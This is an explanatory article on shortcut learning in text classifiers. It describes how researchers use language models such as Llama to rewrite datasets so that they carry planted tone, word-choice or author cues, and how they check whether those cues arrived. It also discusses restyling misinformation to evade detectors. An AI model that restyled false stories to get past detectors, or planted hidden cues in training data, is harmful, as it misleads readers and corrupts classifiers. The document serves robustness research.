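# Planting spurious cues in text data with language models, and how explicit and implicit cues affect classifiers

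## Shortcut learning and why researchers plant cues

Shortcut learning is a machine-learning model's tendency to rely on features that happen to correlate with the right answer in its training data, instead of the evidence that makes the answer right. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped scattered cases under this name and defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Researchers studying shortcuts in text often plant the misleading feature themselves. They have a language model rewrite the texts in a dataset to give them a chosen property, such as a formal tone, and make that property correlate with one label. They then train a classifier on the result and measure how much it relies on the property.

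### How a text classifier works

A text classifier assigns each text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative, or true or false. A large general-purpose language model can do the same job when prompted, but small dedicated classifiers remain in use because they are fast and cheap to run. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026) gives typical response times of 10 to 70 milliseconds for small classifiers and half a second to five seconds for a large model, but cautions that the gap depends on hardware and text length.

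Many of these classifiers have an encoder at their core, which is a model that turns text into numbers and does not write text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, introduced the best-known one at Google. BERT splits a text into words and fragments of words from a vocabulary of 30,000 and puts a special marker in front. Twelve layers (in the smaller version) then compute a vector for every piece, each time drawing on all the other pieces to its left and right. At the end the marker, like every other piece, has a vector of 768 numbers. An encoder classifier takes the marker's vector, *h*, as a summary of the whole text and computes

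y = softmax(hW)

which is the form that Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give. *W* is a table of weights with 768 rows and one column per label. Multiplying *h* by *W* produces one score per label, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two labels *W* holds 1,536 weights. BERT itself holds about 110 million.

Pretraining sets those 110 million weights without labels, by training the model to predict hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles. To build a classifier for beer reviews, someone then collects labelled examples and decides which weights the new training may change. Full fine-tuning changes all of them, including the encoder's, and is what Devlin and colleagues recommend. Freezing the encoder keeps the 110 million weights fixed and trains only the layers on top, which may be *W* alone or a small network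 in its place. Jurafsky and Martin note that people also often update just the last few layers of the encoder and get reasonable results.

Whether the encoder is frozen or fine-tuned affects which shortcuts a classifier can learn. A frozen encoder's vector for a given text doesn't change during training, so the layers on top can use a property of the text only if pretraining already encoded it in that vector in a form they can use. Full fine-tuning can change the vectors so that a faint but useful property becomes prominent. Devlin and colleagues also warn, in a footnote, that the marker's vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence until the model is fine-tuned. Averaging the vectors of all the pieces is a common alternative. So if a classifier on a frozen encoder doesn't use some property of its texts, a fine-tuned one still might.

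### Cue, spurious correlation and shortcut

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with beer reviews. Ordinary drinkers write more casually than professional reviewers and give higher ratings. In a dataset that mixes the two groups, casual writing therefore correlates with high ratings, even though a reviewer's writing style doesn't affect how good the beer is.

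Casual writing is a cue here: a property of a text that has no bearing on its correct label but may be correlated with the label in a dataset. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, write the correlation as

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y)

where *Y* is the label and *A* the property. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 reviews, half of them with high ratings and half with low. Suppose also that 500 are casual, and that 450 of the casual ones have high ratings. Then the probability of a high rating is 0.5 overall and 0.9 among casual reviews, and the two sides of the formula differ.

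The formula alone does not make a correlation spurious, since the word "awful" also shifts the probability of a low rating, and it should. The correlation between tone and rating is spurious because the label is supposed to reflect what the reviewer thought of the beer, which is a judgement about the task. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging, though people usually have firm expectations about it.

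A shortcut is a cue that a classifier has learned to use in place of the evidence that determines the label. A spurious correlation is a property of the dataset, and a classifier trained on that data may or may not learn to use it as a shortcut. Shortcuts can produce accurate predictions on data like the training set. For example, if nine in ten casual beer reviews are favourable, a casual tone is good evidence that a review is favourable. Tone becomes less reliable when the classifier is applied to reviews in which professionals, who write more formally, also like the beer.

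### Why a random test set misses it

Researchers usually evaluate a classifier by setting aside a random part of the data before training and counting correct answers on that part. If they set aside 200 of the 1,000 reviews this way, tone and rating will be about as closely linked in those 200 as in the rest. A classifier that uses only tone, answering "high" for casual reviews and "low" for formal ones, should then get about 180 of the 200 right. So should a classifier that relies on the reviewer's opinion of the beer but errs on one review in ten, whatever the tone. On the 20 or so reviews in which tone and rating disagree, however, the first classifier gets every one wrong and the second gets about 18 right. Researchers would notice this difference only if they scored those reviews separately, which they wouldn't do unless they already suspected tone.

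Geirhos and colleagues show the same thing with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures that followed this pattern, but it had learned to classify by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. As long as the test pictures follow the training pattern, accuracy can't reveal whether a network uses shape, position or the number of white pixels. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions partly on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Tests on scans from other hospitals revealed the fault.

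Collecting more similar data does not help, because the new data has the same correlation. Researchers need a test set that breaks or reverses the link between cue and label, such as one with positive reviews in formal language and negative reviews in casual language.

### A shortcut that nobody planted

The best-documented natural shortcut in text comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). To build SNLI and MultiNLI, two large datasets for the task, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write a hypothesis of each kind. Workers found quick ways to do this, and the quickest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*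 (2025) gives the example of a premise about a boy in a pool and a hypothesis that nobody is in the pool. It reports that the word pair "nobody is" appears in the training data only under the contradiction label.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how well such habits predict the label. They trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Although the correct label depends on how the hypothesis relates to its premise, the classifier labelled 67% of SNLI correctly and about 53% of MultiNLI, where always choosing the most common label would score about 35%. Negation words pointed to contradiction, long hypotheses to neutral, and generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" to entailment. The instructions probably contributed to the use of generic words, because the example shown to workers described two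 dogs running through a field as animals outdoors. A cue of this origin is usually called an "artifact", a term that *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) uses alongside "dataset bias".

Few examples contradict the negation rule. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that in one widely used training set drawn from MultiNLI, 1,521 of 206,175 examples combine a negation word with the entailment label, or about seven in every 1,000.

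In the heavily studied MultiNLI dataset, the word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 with contradiction, meaning that the odds of that label are nearly three times as high when the word is present. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that this alone does not show whether a BERT model trained on the data uses the word. They edited cues out of examples, checked how the predictions changed, and found that BERT depended on contradiction cues that RoBERTa, a closely related model trained on the same examples, did not depend on.

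### The case for planting, and its price

A researcher who works with natural data therefore has to search for spurious cues first, and the search can miss some. Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model propose candidate patterns and then filter them with statistical tests, so their method can't find a pattern that the model never proposes. In *Truth over Tricks* (2025), Wan, Wu and colleagues study classifiers that separate true news from false. They start from four suspected cues: sentiment, style, topic and how predictable the wording is. They had to train further classifiers to label each article for such properties, so any mistakes in those labels affect the measurement.

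Natural cues are also hard to remove. Gururangan and colleagues observe that deleting every contradiction containing the word "no" from an inference dataset creates a new cue, because the word then appears mostly under neutral and entailment. Natural cues also occur alongside other differences between texts. A formal beer review and a casual one probably have different authors, who may have drunk different beers and noticed different things about them. Tone is therefore only one possible reason a classifier might treat the two reviews differently.

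Planting a cue avoids most of these problems. The researcher chooses the cue, knows which texts were meant to carry it, and can adjust its strength. Zhou and colleagues do this with a parameter, λ, which runs from 0 to 1 and scales how closely the cue tracks the label. The researcher can also compare each altered text with the original. The same beer review can appear in a formal and a casual version, so that the tone changes while the author, beer and verdict stay the same, to the extent that the rewriting preserves them.

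Planted cues are less realistic than natural ones, which limits what researchers can conclude from them. A natural cue tends to appear in a minority of texts; Gururangan and colleagues stress that even the words that best predict a label in their study are not very frequent. A planted cue can appear in every text of a dataset and match the label far more closely than any cue crowd workers produce by accident. If a classifier follows the planted cue, researchers can conclude that classifiers of that kind will follow such a cue when it is equally common and reliable. Only natural data can show whether any classifier now in use has encountered a cue like it.

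Wan and colleagues also justify planting cues as a way to simulate an attack, since someone who wants to spread false stories could have a language model restyle them to get past a detector. That seems like a good reason to restyle the test articles. It does less to justify tying the style to a label in the training data, because an attacker would also need some way to influence that data.

### From inserted words to rewritten texts

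Most early planted cues were a letter, a punctuation mark or a word that researchers added by rule to the beginning or end of a text, leaving the rest unchanged. Zhou and colleagues include such a cue in their own benchmark, the word "honestly" in front of a sentence. An inserted word is certain to be there, a one-line program can confirm it, and it hardly changes the meaning. But it is easy to detect, and Zhou and colleagues complain that such cues are unrealistically simple and that researchers can learn little from them about the subtler regularities of real text.

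Tone is harder to plant by rule because it involves vocabulary, sentence length and syntax. Zhou and colleagues knew of no classification dataset that varied style on purpose, so they had Llama 2, an openly available language model, rewrite reviews in formal or casual language, and in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway. Wan and colleagues used the newer and smaller Llama 3 8B on news and rumours. Some of their prompts specify a property of the text, such as a formal tone or simple words. Others give only a trait of the supposed author (young or elderly, male or female), without describing how such a person would write.

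Zhou and colleagues list several problems with using a language model to rewrite reviews. A low limit on output length can cut off a long review before its main point, while a high limit can lead to padding. A lukewarm review may also become more positive or negative than its label indicates. In addition, a language model is less reliable at planting a cue than a program that inserts a fixed word such as "honestly". A model told to write as an elderly man may produce text that nobody could distinguish from a young woman's.

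## How a language model rewrites a text to carry a cue

To plant a cue by rewriting, a researcher gives a language model a source text and an instruction, then replaces the source text in the dataset with the model's output. This model is called the injector. Wan and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the version of Meta's Llama 3 8B trained to follow instructions. They ran it on up to 1,000 texts from each of 16 datasets of true and false news stories, rumours and short factual claims.

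To vary tone, the researchers prompt the model to rewrite a passage "without any explanations" and specify that "the content should be the same". They then add the instruction "Make sure the tone of the rewritten passage is f", followed by the passage. They replace *f* with "formal" or "informal" and keep the rest of the prompt fixed, so any difference between the two outputs comes from that one word. They presumably rule out explanations because chat models often begin with a remark such as "Here is the rewritten passage", which would otherwise end up in the dataset.

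The last choice is the injector's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. At temperatures above 0, the model draws a token at random according to these probabilities, and higher temperatures make improbable tokens more likely to be chosen. At 0, it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same rewrite every time. Wan and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for this reason.

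That setting can erase a faint cue. Suppose an injector is choosing between "big" and "large", and gives "big" a probability of 0.60 when the prompt describes a young author and 0.55 when it describes an old one. The description has changed the probabilities, but at temperature 0 the injector writes "big" both times. If it drew at random instead, "large" would turn up slightly more often in the old author's texts, and over thousands of texts a classifier might pick that up. (The numbers are invented.)

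### Prompts that name a property, an author or neither

Wan and colleagues use three families of prompts. In explicit injection, the slot in the prompt holds a property of the text, which can be tone, word choice (simple or complex) or sentiment (positive or negative).

In implicit injection, the slot holds a description of the author, which is young or elder in one prompt and male or female in the other. The prompt opens with "You are f" and continues like the tone prompt, but without the request about tone. Wan and colleagues took the idea from research that uses language models to simulate samples of people. However, the prompt has no instruction to make the passage sound like its new author. The injector only has to rewrite the passage and keep the content the same, which it can do while ignoring the opening sentence.

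The remaining three prompts don't name a property to vary or an author. Wan and colleagues call them "vanilla" prompts, but "generic rewriting" is a plainer name. They come from Chen and Shu's *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (2023), which studies how people might use language models to produce misinformation. Each prompt matches a possible motive. Someone might paraphrase a false story to hide who wrote it, rewrite it to make it more convincing, or expand one false sentence into a news item, which Chen and Shu call open-ended generation.

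These prompts are less neutral than the name "vanilla" suggests. The rewriting prompt specifies a style that is "serious, calm and informative", which sets a tone, and the open-ended prompt sets a format by specifying "a piece of news". If a classifier can tell the outputs of the three prompts apart, it can use the differences as a cue, even though nobody asked for a formal or informal version.

The three families give 13 versions of each source text: three generic, six explicit and four implicit. The 16 datasets hold about 12,500 texts, which makes more than 160,000 rewrites in total. The examples that Wan and colleagues print show how differently the prompts work.

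### One text in two tones

One of the source texts is a short message about the 2014 hostage crisis in Sydney. It denies that the city closed its airspace and that police arrested a second suspect, and it mentions some debunked myths. The table shows the original message beside its formal and informal rewrites.

| Source | Formal version | Informal version |
|---|---|---|
| (no opening phrase) | "It is hereby clarified that" | "So, to set the record straight" |
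| "wasn't closed" | "remained operational and was not subject to closure" | "wasn't shut down" |
| "wasn't arrested" | "was not apprehended" | "wasn't hauled in" |
| "debunked" | "thoroughly debunked" | "busted" |
| (no linking words between sentences) | "Furthermore", "Additionally" | (none between sentences) |

The only content words the two rewrites share are "Sydney", "airspace", "terror", "suspect" and "myths". A reader could probably guess the tone of either version from a single clause. A classifier could detect it from the verbs, the contractions or the opening phrase.

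Asking a language model to change one property of a text tends to change others too, so a classifier could also use length. The source has 13 words, the informal version 26 and the formal version 35. If formal rewrites are regularly longer than informal ones, a classifier can do well by counting words alone. That would still be a shortcut, but it wouldn't show that the classifier had learned to recognise formality.

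### One text by two authors

The printed example for gender is a headline about the Virgin Islands, which "Allows National Guard To Seize Guns, Ammo" ahead of Hurricane Irma. The male and female rewrites both add "The" at the front, change "Allows" to "Allow" and replace "Ahead Of" with "Before". They differ in two places, where the male version has "To Seize" and "Guns, Ammo" and the female version has "to Seize" and "Guns and Ammo".

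Neither difference has any obvious connection with gender. The version of BERT that Zhou and colleagues use converts all text to lower case before processing it, so the two headlines would then differ only in a comma and the word "and". The pair doesn't seem unusual, because Wan and colleagues report that the male and female versions of a text are on average far more alike than the formal and informal versions.

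Age changed the wording more, at least in the example Wan and colleagues chose. The source is a clumsy message about lightning striking a river. In the young author's version, the reader has never "seen this rare natural phenomenon"; in the elder's, the reader has never "witnessed this extraordinary natural occurrence". The young version also has "I'm willing to take the bet" and an exclamation mark, while the elder version has "I wager" and uses "spectacle" and "astonishing" for the event. They conclude that the age and gender prompts fail to bring out the author's characteristics, and that "we cannot distinguish the specific attributes".

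That seems right for the hurricane headline but a little harsh for the lightning example. A reader asked which version the older author wrote might well choose the one with "wager", but could just as easily describe the difference as one of formality or rare vocabulary, cues that the explicit prompts specify directly. A classifier can also use the difference without linking it to age, as long as it recurs from text to text, and one example can't show whether it does.

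Short texts also limit how much the injector can change. In nine of the 16 datasets, the average text has fewer than 50 words, and in seven of those it has fewer than 20. If the injector must keep the content of a 15-word headline, it can change little else to reflect the author's age or gender.

### Style rewriting with a larger injector

Zhou and colleagues used a much larger model, Llama 2 70B, to rewrite restaurant and business reviews from Yelp and texts from Go Emotions, a dataset labelled by emotion. Their prompts describe the style they want, whereas Wan and colleagues name it with a single adjective. The formal prompt asks for "complex sentence structures and professional language", and the casual prompt asks for short, simple sentences and spoken words. Both forbid changing the meaning. Describing the style makes the rewriting task less ambiguous, but it also means the researchers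 have decided in advance that formality means complicated sentences.

Two other prompts instruct the model to rewrite a text as if William Shakespeare or Ernest Hemingway had written it. Neither prompt includes an instruction to keep the meaning, which is surprising because a model is probably more likely to change the meaning of a restaurant review when imitating Shakespeare than when writing formal English.

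Zhou and colleagues illustrate the styles with beer reviews. The formal version of "Great balance. Awesome mouthfeel." describes "remarkable equilibrium on the palate", and the Shakespearean version describes "a brew of wondrous balance". A review that calls the mouthfeel awful and the beer "dead flat" becomes, in the Hemingway style, "A damn mess. Flabby, sticky, nearly flat as a pancake." The Sydney message was shown in both contrasting styles, but none of these reviews is. The formal and Shakespearean examples are favourable, while the casual and Hemingway examples are unfavourable, so opinion and style change together.

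### What "explicit" means

The two papers use "explicit" differently. Wan and colleagues call an injection explicit if the prompt names the property that the text should have. Zhou and colleagues apply the word to the finished text. They call inserted words "unrealistically explicit" and count a formal tone among the subtler cues. Wan and colleagues classify a formal tone as explicit, although the language models in both papers received much the same request to add it.

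The two papers can both be right about formal tone, even though explicit cues harm classifiers in the first and subtle cues harm them in the second. It helps to consider separately what the prompt names, how visible the result is, and where in the text the cue sits.

| Planted cue | What the prompt names | How visible it is | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "honestly" | Nothing; a program adds the word | Obvious | One word |
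| Formal or informal tone | A property of the text | Obvious in the Sydney message | Throughout |
| Shakespeare's or Hemingway's style | An author | Obvious in the beer reviews | Throughout |
| Young or elderly author | A trait of the author | Noticeable in the lightning message | Throughout |
| Male or female author | A trait of the author | Almost invisible in the hurricane headline | A capital letter and a comma |

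The Shakespeare prompt names an author and no property of the text, just as the prompts for age and gender do, but it plants an obvious cue. Implicit prompting alone therefore doesn't explain why the gender rewrites are faint. One possible explanation is that Llama has a clear pattern for Shakespeare's English but none for how a woman would write a headline about the National Guard. Another is that the prompts are worded differently. Zhou and colleagues ask for a text "as if it was written by" the author, which is a request to imitate, while Wan and colleagues only tell the injector who it is. Asking for a headline as if an elderly woman had written it could help separate the two explanations, but neither paper includes such a prompt.

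A program can check for an inserted word, but a cue spread over a whole text is harder to check for. Ravuru and Srivastava sort cues into lexical, structural and relational types. For each cue, they have a language model write an expression that a computer can evaluate as true or false on any text. A cue like "sounds formal" is hard to express this way, except through stand-ins such as the absence of contractions.

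A cue at one position in the text need not be a fixed word. Zhou and colleagues also add an opening sentence in which the reviewer claims to have written the review in a particular country or city. The names in the test set don't occur in the training set, so a classifier has to recognise whether the place is a country or a city instead of relying on memorised names.

Researchers still use simple insertions. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses a task in which a model judges whether a proposed solution to a maths problem is correct. The cue is one of three sentences added at the end, in which a user says they think the solution is correct, think it is incorrect, or are unsure. Rewriting would be a poor choice for this task because a paraphrase might fix or break a step in the maths, while an added sentence leaves the problem and solution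 unchanged.

### Invented details and cut-off texts

Injectors often add things that the source doesn't contain. They add the most with the open-ended prompt because, unlike the paraphrase and rewriting prompts, it doesn't require the content to stay the same. Wan and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence report that hostages are being held in a Sydney café. The paraphrase adds nothing. The rewriting version adds that the authorities are "working diligently" towards a safe outcome. The open-ended version adds a headline, eyewitnesses, several calls to the police, a start time of about 2 pm for the siege, and reports that "a gunman is among the hostages".

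These additions are a serious problem in a dataset about truth and falsehood. If the source is true, the expanded report is also labeled true even though the injector made up the time of day, so a classifier that marked it as false would be partly right.

Prompts that require the same content reduce the problem but don't remove it. One source is a report that a passenger plane has crashed in the French Alps, with no mention of a cause or deaths. The version in complex words adds a "catastrophic failure" and a "calamitous loss of life". Another source is about a shark on a freeway in Texas. The positive version adds a photo that is "making waves". In the negative version, someone "apparently" spotted the shark, which makes the claim more cautious. Wan and colleagues judge that their sentiment and tone prompts leave the truth of a text unchanged. That may hold for the central claim, but "apparently"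 matters when the label depends on whether the claim is true.

Long texts cause trouble too. The average length of Wan and colleagues' texts ranges from about 11 words for factual claims to nearly 1,100 for political news stories, and it exceeds 100 words in seven of the datasets. The open-ended prompt still introduces each text as "a sentence".

Zhou and colleagues warn that the output limit can cut off a long review, and this could affect one style more than the other. If formal versions run longer, as in the Sydney example, more of them will be cut off mid-sentence, and a classifier could then recognise formal texts by their missing endings. For the style cues, Zhou and colleagues used 5,000 Yelp reviews for training and validation and another 5,000 for testing, half as many as for the inserted words, because rewriting the full set would have taken too long.

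### Rewriting both classes, and refusals

Chen and Shu rewrote only misinformation, which suited their question of whether people and detectors could recognise it. Wan and colleagues used the same prompts but put true texts through the injector as well. Suppose a researcher had 500 true and 500 false messages, made the false ones formal and left the true ones unchanged. A classifier that separated the two groups might have learned to recognise either formality or text written by Llama. Both rewrites of the lightning example correct the source's misspelling of "lightning" and its faulty verb. With such corrections, a spelling mistake in the researcher's dataset would be good evidence that a message was true.

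Rewriting both classes with the same prompts exposes true and false texts equally to the injector's style. It also produces formal and informal versions of each text, so researchers can pair either tone with either label. Wan and colleagues took a similar precaution when building two datasets of factual claims. A language model supplied the wrong answers, but they used the same grammatical rules to turn right and wrong answers into sentences, so that the model's style would not mark the false ones.

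The method works only if the injector treats both classes alike, and Llama 3 did not. Under the age and gender prompts, it often refused to rewrite false texts, with answers such as "I cannot rewrite the passage as it contains misinformation". Wan and colleagues attribute this to training on human feedback, in which developers use people's ratings of answers to shape a model's behaviour. Chen and Shu tried each of their prompts 100 times with ChatGPT. It never refused to paraphrase, rewrite or expand a false text, but it refused 95 of 100 direct requests to write a piece of misinformation. They suggest that ChatGPT accepted the other prompts because they don't contain words such as "misinformation". The age and gender prompts don't contain that word either, so Llama 3 was apparently reacting to the passages.

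Refusals could distort a comparison of explicit and implicit injection in two ways. First, a refusal looks the same whether the supposed author is male or female, so it carries no cue, and each one weakens the planted cue in the dataset. Second, if refusals stayed in the data, a classifier could learn that "I cannot rewrite the passage" means "false", and this would still hold in a test set that reverses the link between cue and label. The classifier would then score well on those items without judging whether any text is true, and implicit injection would look less harmful than it is. Removing the refusals would avoid this but leave fewer false texts than true ones. Replacing them with the original texts would again put human-written messages in only one class. Wan and colleagues don't report how many refusals they got or what they did with them, so the size of the distortion is unknown.

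## Checking that the cue arrived and the label survived

Researchers have to check that the rewritten texts contain the cue and that their labels are still correct, because a classifier's accuracy can't establish either. If the cue seems to have no effect on accuracy, the classifier may be robust, or the injector may have failed to add the cue. If accuracy drops sharply, the classifier may be relying on the cue, or the injector may have changed the meaning of some texts so that their labels are now wrong.

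### Measuring a cue with a program

Wan and colleagues checked two of their cues automatically. For sentiment, they ran an existing classifier over Pheme, a dataset of 1,000 short messages, before and after rewriting. The classifier grades texts on a five-point scale, which they merged into negative, neutral and positive. After rewriting, many more texts had the requested sentiment, and fewer were neutral or had the opposite sentiment.

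For word choice, they used a search tool called infini-gram to count how often each word occurs in a very large collection of documents. They report 52,239,855 occurrences of "plane" and 1,455 of "airliner", so "airliner" counts as the more complex word. They scored each text by the geometric mean of its word counts (the *n*th root of the product of *n* counts), which stops one very common word from dominating the score. For a text containing only "plane" and "airliner", the ordinary average would be about 26 million and the geometric mean about 276,000. The simple and complex versions had clearly different distributions of scores.

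Age and gender have no comparable measure, and Wan and colleagues had none for tone either. For these they relied on people.

### Asking people which version is which

Wan and colleagues drew 50 pairs of texts for each of four cues: tone, word choice, age and gender. The two texts in a pair were rewrites of the same source under opposite instructions. Three experts then answered questions such as which text had the more complex word choice, and could pick the first, the second or "uncertain".

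The researchers scored the answers with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for lucky guesses:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pairs on which the expert's answer matches the instruction given to the injector, and p_e is the share that would match by chance, given how often each answer occurs. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing. Suppose the complex version comes first in 25 of the 50 pairs and an expert is right on 45. Then p_o is 45/50 = 0.9, and p_e is 0.5 because each order occurs in half the pairs, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

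An "uncertain" answer always counts as a disagreement, because one of the two texts did come from the instruction in question. If an expert answers "uncertain" 40 times and gets the other ten pairs right, five of each order, p_o is 0.2 and p_e is 0.1, so kappa is only 0.11. Kappa can therefore be low even when the cue is obvious in a minority of texts.

The table shows the experts' scores beside the automatic checks and the average similarity between opposite versions of a text.

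| Cue | Automatic check | Kappa of the three experts | Similarity of opposite versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Sentiment classifier | (none) | 0.622 |
| Tone | (none) | 0.735, 0.878, 0.842 | 0.688 |
| Word choice | Word counts | 1.000, 1.000, 0.960 | 0.679 |
| Age | (none) | −0.009, −0.003, 0.015 | 0.915 |
| Gender | (none) | 0.000, 0.026, 0.026 | 0.933 |

If the experts rarely answered "uncertain" about tone, their scores correspond to roughly 43 to 47 correct answers out of 50. For age and gender they did no better than chance. Wan and colleagues put the average kappa for these two cues at 0.035, although the six scores they list average 0.009. The discrepancy hardly matters, since even a kappa of 0.026 means an expert got only about two more pairs right than wrong. The experts also often chose "uncertain" for age and gender, but Wan and colleagues don't say how often.

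The experts saw both versions side by side, which made their task easier than a classifier's, since a classifier gets one text at a time. The formal version of a casual tweet may be less formal than the informal version of a news story, so people would probably score lower on tone if they had to label single texts. The experts failed on age and gender even with both versions in view, which is fairly strong evidence that readers can't see those cues, though there could still be a slight effect. A reader who could pick the older author 55% of the time would get about 27 or 28 pairs right out of 50, which could easily happen by chance.

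### How far apart the two versions are

The similarity scores, from a measure that Wan and colleagues don't name, agree with the experts' judgments. Refusals can't explain the whole gap between the scores for age and gender and those for the explicit cues, though they could have raised the age and gender scores, since two identical refusals are perfectly similar. Llama 3 refused mainly to rewrite misinformation, which makes up about half of the texts. Even if it had refused all of these in identical words, and all the refusals had stayed in the data, the remaining pairs would have to average 0.83 to produce the reported 0.915 for age. That is still well above the 0.688 for tone.

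A similarity score measures how much two versions differ, not whether they differ in the same way each time. If an injector ended every male version with a full stop and every female version without one, the versions would be almost identical, but a classifier could tell them apart perfectly. Two free paraphrases of a sentence might share few words yet have no regular difference between them. So a similarity of 0.933 makes a strong gender cue unlikely but doesn't rule out a small, consistent one.

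### What a classifier can detect and a reader can't

Recoverability is how accurately a reader or a trained model can tell from the text alone which cue the injector was asked to add. It can differ widely between people and models. As far as Wan and colleagues report, the experts saw no labelled examples, so they had to rely on their own ideas of how older people or women write. A classifier trains on hundreds of labelled examples. If the two versions of most headlines differed in capitalisation, as those of the hurricane headline did, a classifier that distinguishes capital letters could learn the pattern quickly, while a reader would have no reason to connect capitals with men.

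The direct way to measure machine recoverability is to train a probe, a classifier that identifies only the cue. For age, researchers would remove the refusals and label each remaining rewrite "young" or "elder" according to its prompt. They would set aside a fifth of the source texts for testing, keeping both versions of each text on the same side of the split so memorised wording doesn't distort the result. After training on the rest, the probe would label the held-out rewrites, where guessing would get 50% right. With the roughly 12,500 source texts that Wan and colleagues collected, the test would cover about 5,000 rewrites, enough to distinguish 53% accuracy from chance.

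The probe should use the same encoder as the main experiment, once frozen and once fully fine-tuned. If the frozen version scores 50% and the fine-tuned version 70%, the cue is in the texts but a classifier on the frozen encoder cannot detect it. If both score 50%, the cue is probably missing. A classifier can be said to ignore a cue only if a probe with the same encoder can detect it. A second probe, given only the length of each text, would show whether "formality" mostly means longer texts.

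Wan and colleagues came closest to this with an experiment on AntiVax, a dataset of tweets about vaccines. They varied the share of training examples in which the cue went with the same label as in the test set. As this share approaches 100%, a classifier that can detect the cue can get nearly every answer right without judging the claims. The accuracy of DeBERTa, a close relative of BERT, did approach 100% for most of the cues, but not for age or gender, which suggests that those two cues were weak for a machine as well. But the experiment used only one dataset and a frozen encoder, so a fine-tuned probe might still detect them.

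They also tested whether classifiers learned to recognise sentiment itself. They trained DeBERTa to detect misinformation in texts where sentiment predicted the label, then tested it on two ordinary sentiment datasets. Its accuracy rose by up to 26.7%, although it had never trained on sentiment labels. This suggests the model had learned something about sentiment, and more than a by-product of the rewriting such as length.

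### Whether the text still makes the same claim

To check the labels, Wan and colleagues compared each rewrite with its source on two standard scores. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, relative to their lengths. BERTScore compares the vectors that an encoder computes for the words, so "arrested" and "apprehended" count as a close match. Both scores were much higher for real pairs than for shuffled pairs, in which the rewrite came from a different source. Real pairs can easily score higher in this comparison, because the texts in a shuffled pair may describe unrelated events, such as a shark in Texas and a plane crash in France.

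ROUGE-L and BERTScore measure similarity to the source, so a false rewrite can still score well. The Sydney message contains the sentence "A second terror suspect wasn't arrested", and its formal version is "Furthermore, a second terror suspect was not apprehended". The two share four words in order. Doubling that and dividing by the 14 words in both sentences gives a ROUGE-L of 0.57. The false sentence "A second terror suspect was arrested" shares five words with the source and scores 0.83. BERTScore would rate the formal version higher than ROUGE-L does, but the false one would probably still do well, because almost every word matches.

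People can catch a reversal like this. Wan and colleagues gave three experts 100 pairs of a source and its rewrite, mixed with 100 pairs of unrelated texts, and asked whether the two texts in each pair described the same fact. The experts were right on 94.0%, 87.0% and 92.5% of the pairs, an average of 91.2%. They also agreed closely with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people) of 0.838.

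The 91.2% figure includes pairs of unrelated texts, which made up half the total and are easy to tell apart, so it is not the share of rewrites that kept their facts. If the experts made no errors on the unrelated pairs, they accepted only 88, 74 and 85 of the 100 rewrites as stating the same fact, an average of 82%. Some of the rejections may be the experts' own mistakes, and some may come from the open-ended prompt, which leads the model to invent details freely. The 100 rewrites covered 16 datasets and every type of prompt, so there were too few of any one type to assess it separately.

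### Retraining without a planted correlation

Wan and colleagues also retrained their classifiers on rewritten texts in which the cue had no link to the label. If the labels no longer fit the texts after rewriting, the classifiers should have had trouble learning them. Averaged over the 16 datasets, BERT's accuracy fell from 78.1% on the original texts to between 73.2% and 76.0% on the rewrites, depending on the prompt. DeBERTa's fell from 80.2% to between 73.7% and 76.4%. Wan and colleagues call these changes minor, and they are small enough to rule out widespread damage to the labels on most datasets. However, the accuracy lost to rewriting alone should not be attributed to a cue.

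Accuracy fell much more than average on one dataset, FakeNews. Generic rewriting reduced BERT's accuracy from 78.1% to 56.6% and DeBERTa's from 99.0% to 80.2%. The injector may have changed whether the stories were true. Or true and false stories may have already differed in style, and rewriting may have erased a natural cue that the classifiers had been using. Retraining can't distinguish between these explanations.

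The check is also useless where a classifier can barely do the task. On the two datasets of short factual claims, BERT scored 58.5% and 54.5% on the original texts, when guessing would give 50%. Its score would therefore barely change if the injector altered dates and names. These are also the texts in which one altered word is most likely to make a true claim false.

The retraining results weakly suggest that few refusals stayed in the data. If many had stayed, they would have marked texts as false, and accuracy on the age and gender rewrites should have risen, but on average it fell for both BERT and DeBERTa. Wan and colleagues may have removed the refusals, or there may have been too few to raise accuracy much.

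### Asking a language model to judge the rewrites

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o compare their restyled texts with the originals (an appendix gives the model as GPT-4). It rated each pair from 1 to 5 on whether the rewrite kept the meaning and attitude, and on whether it added or omitted information. All the average scores were between 4 and 5, which they take as evidence of high quality.

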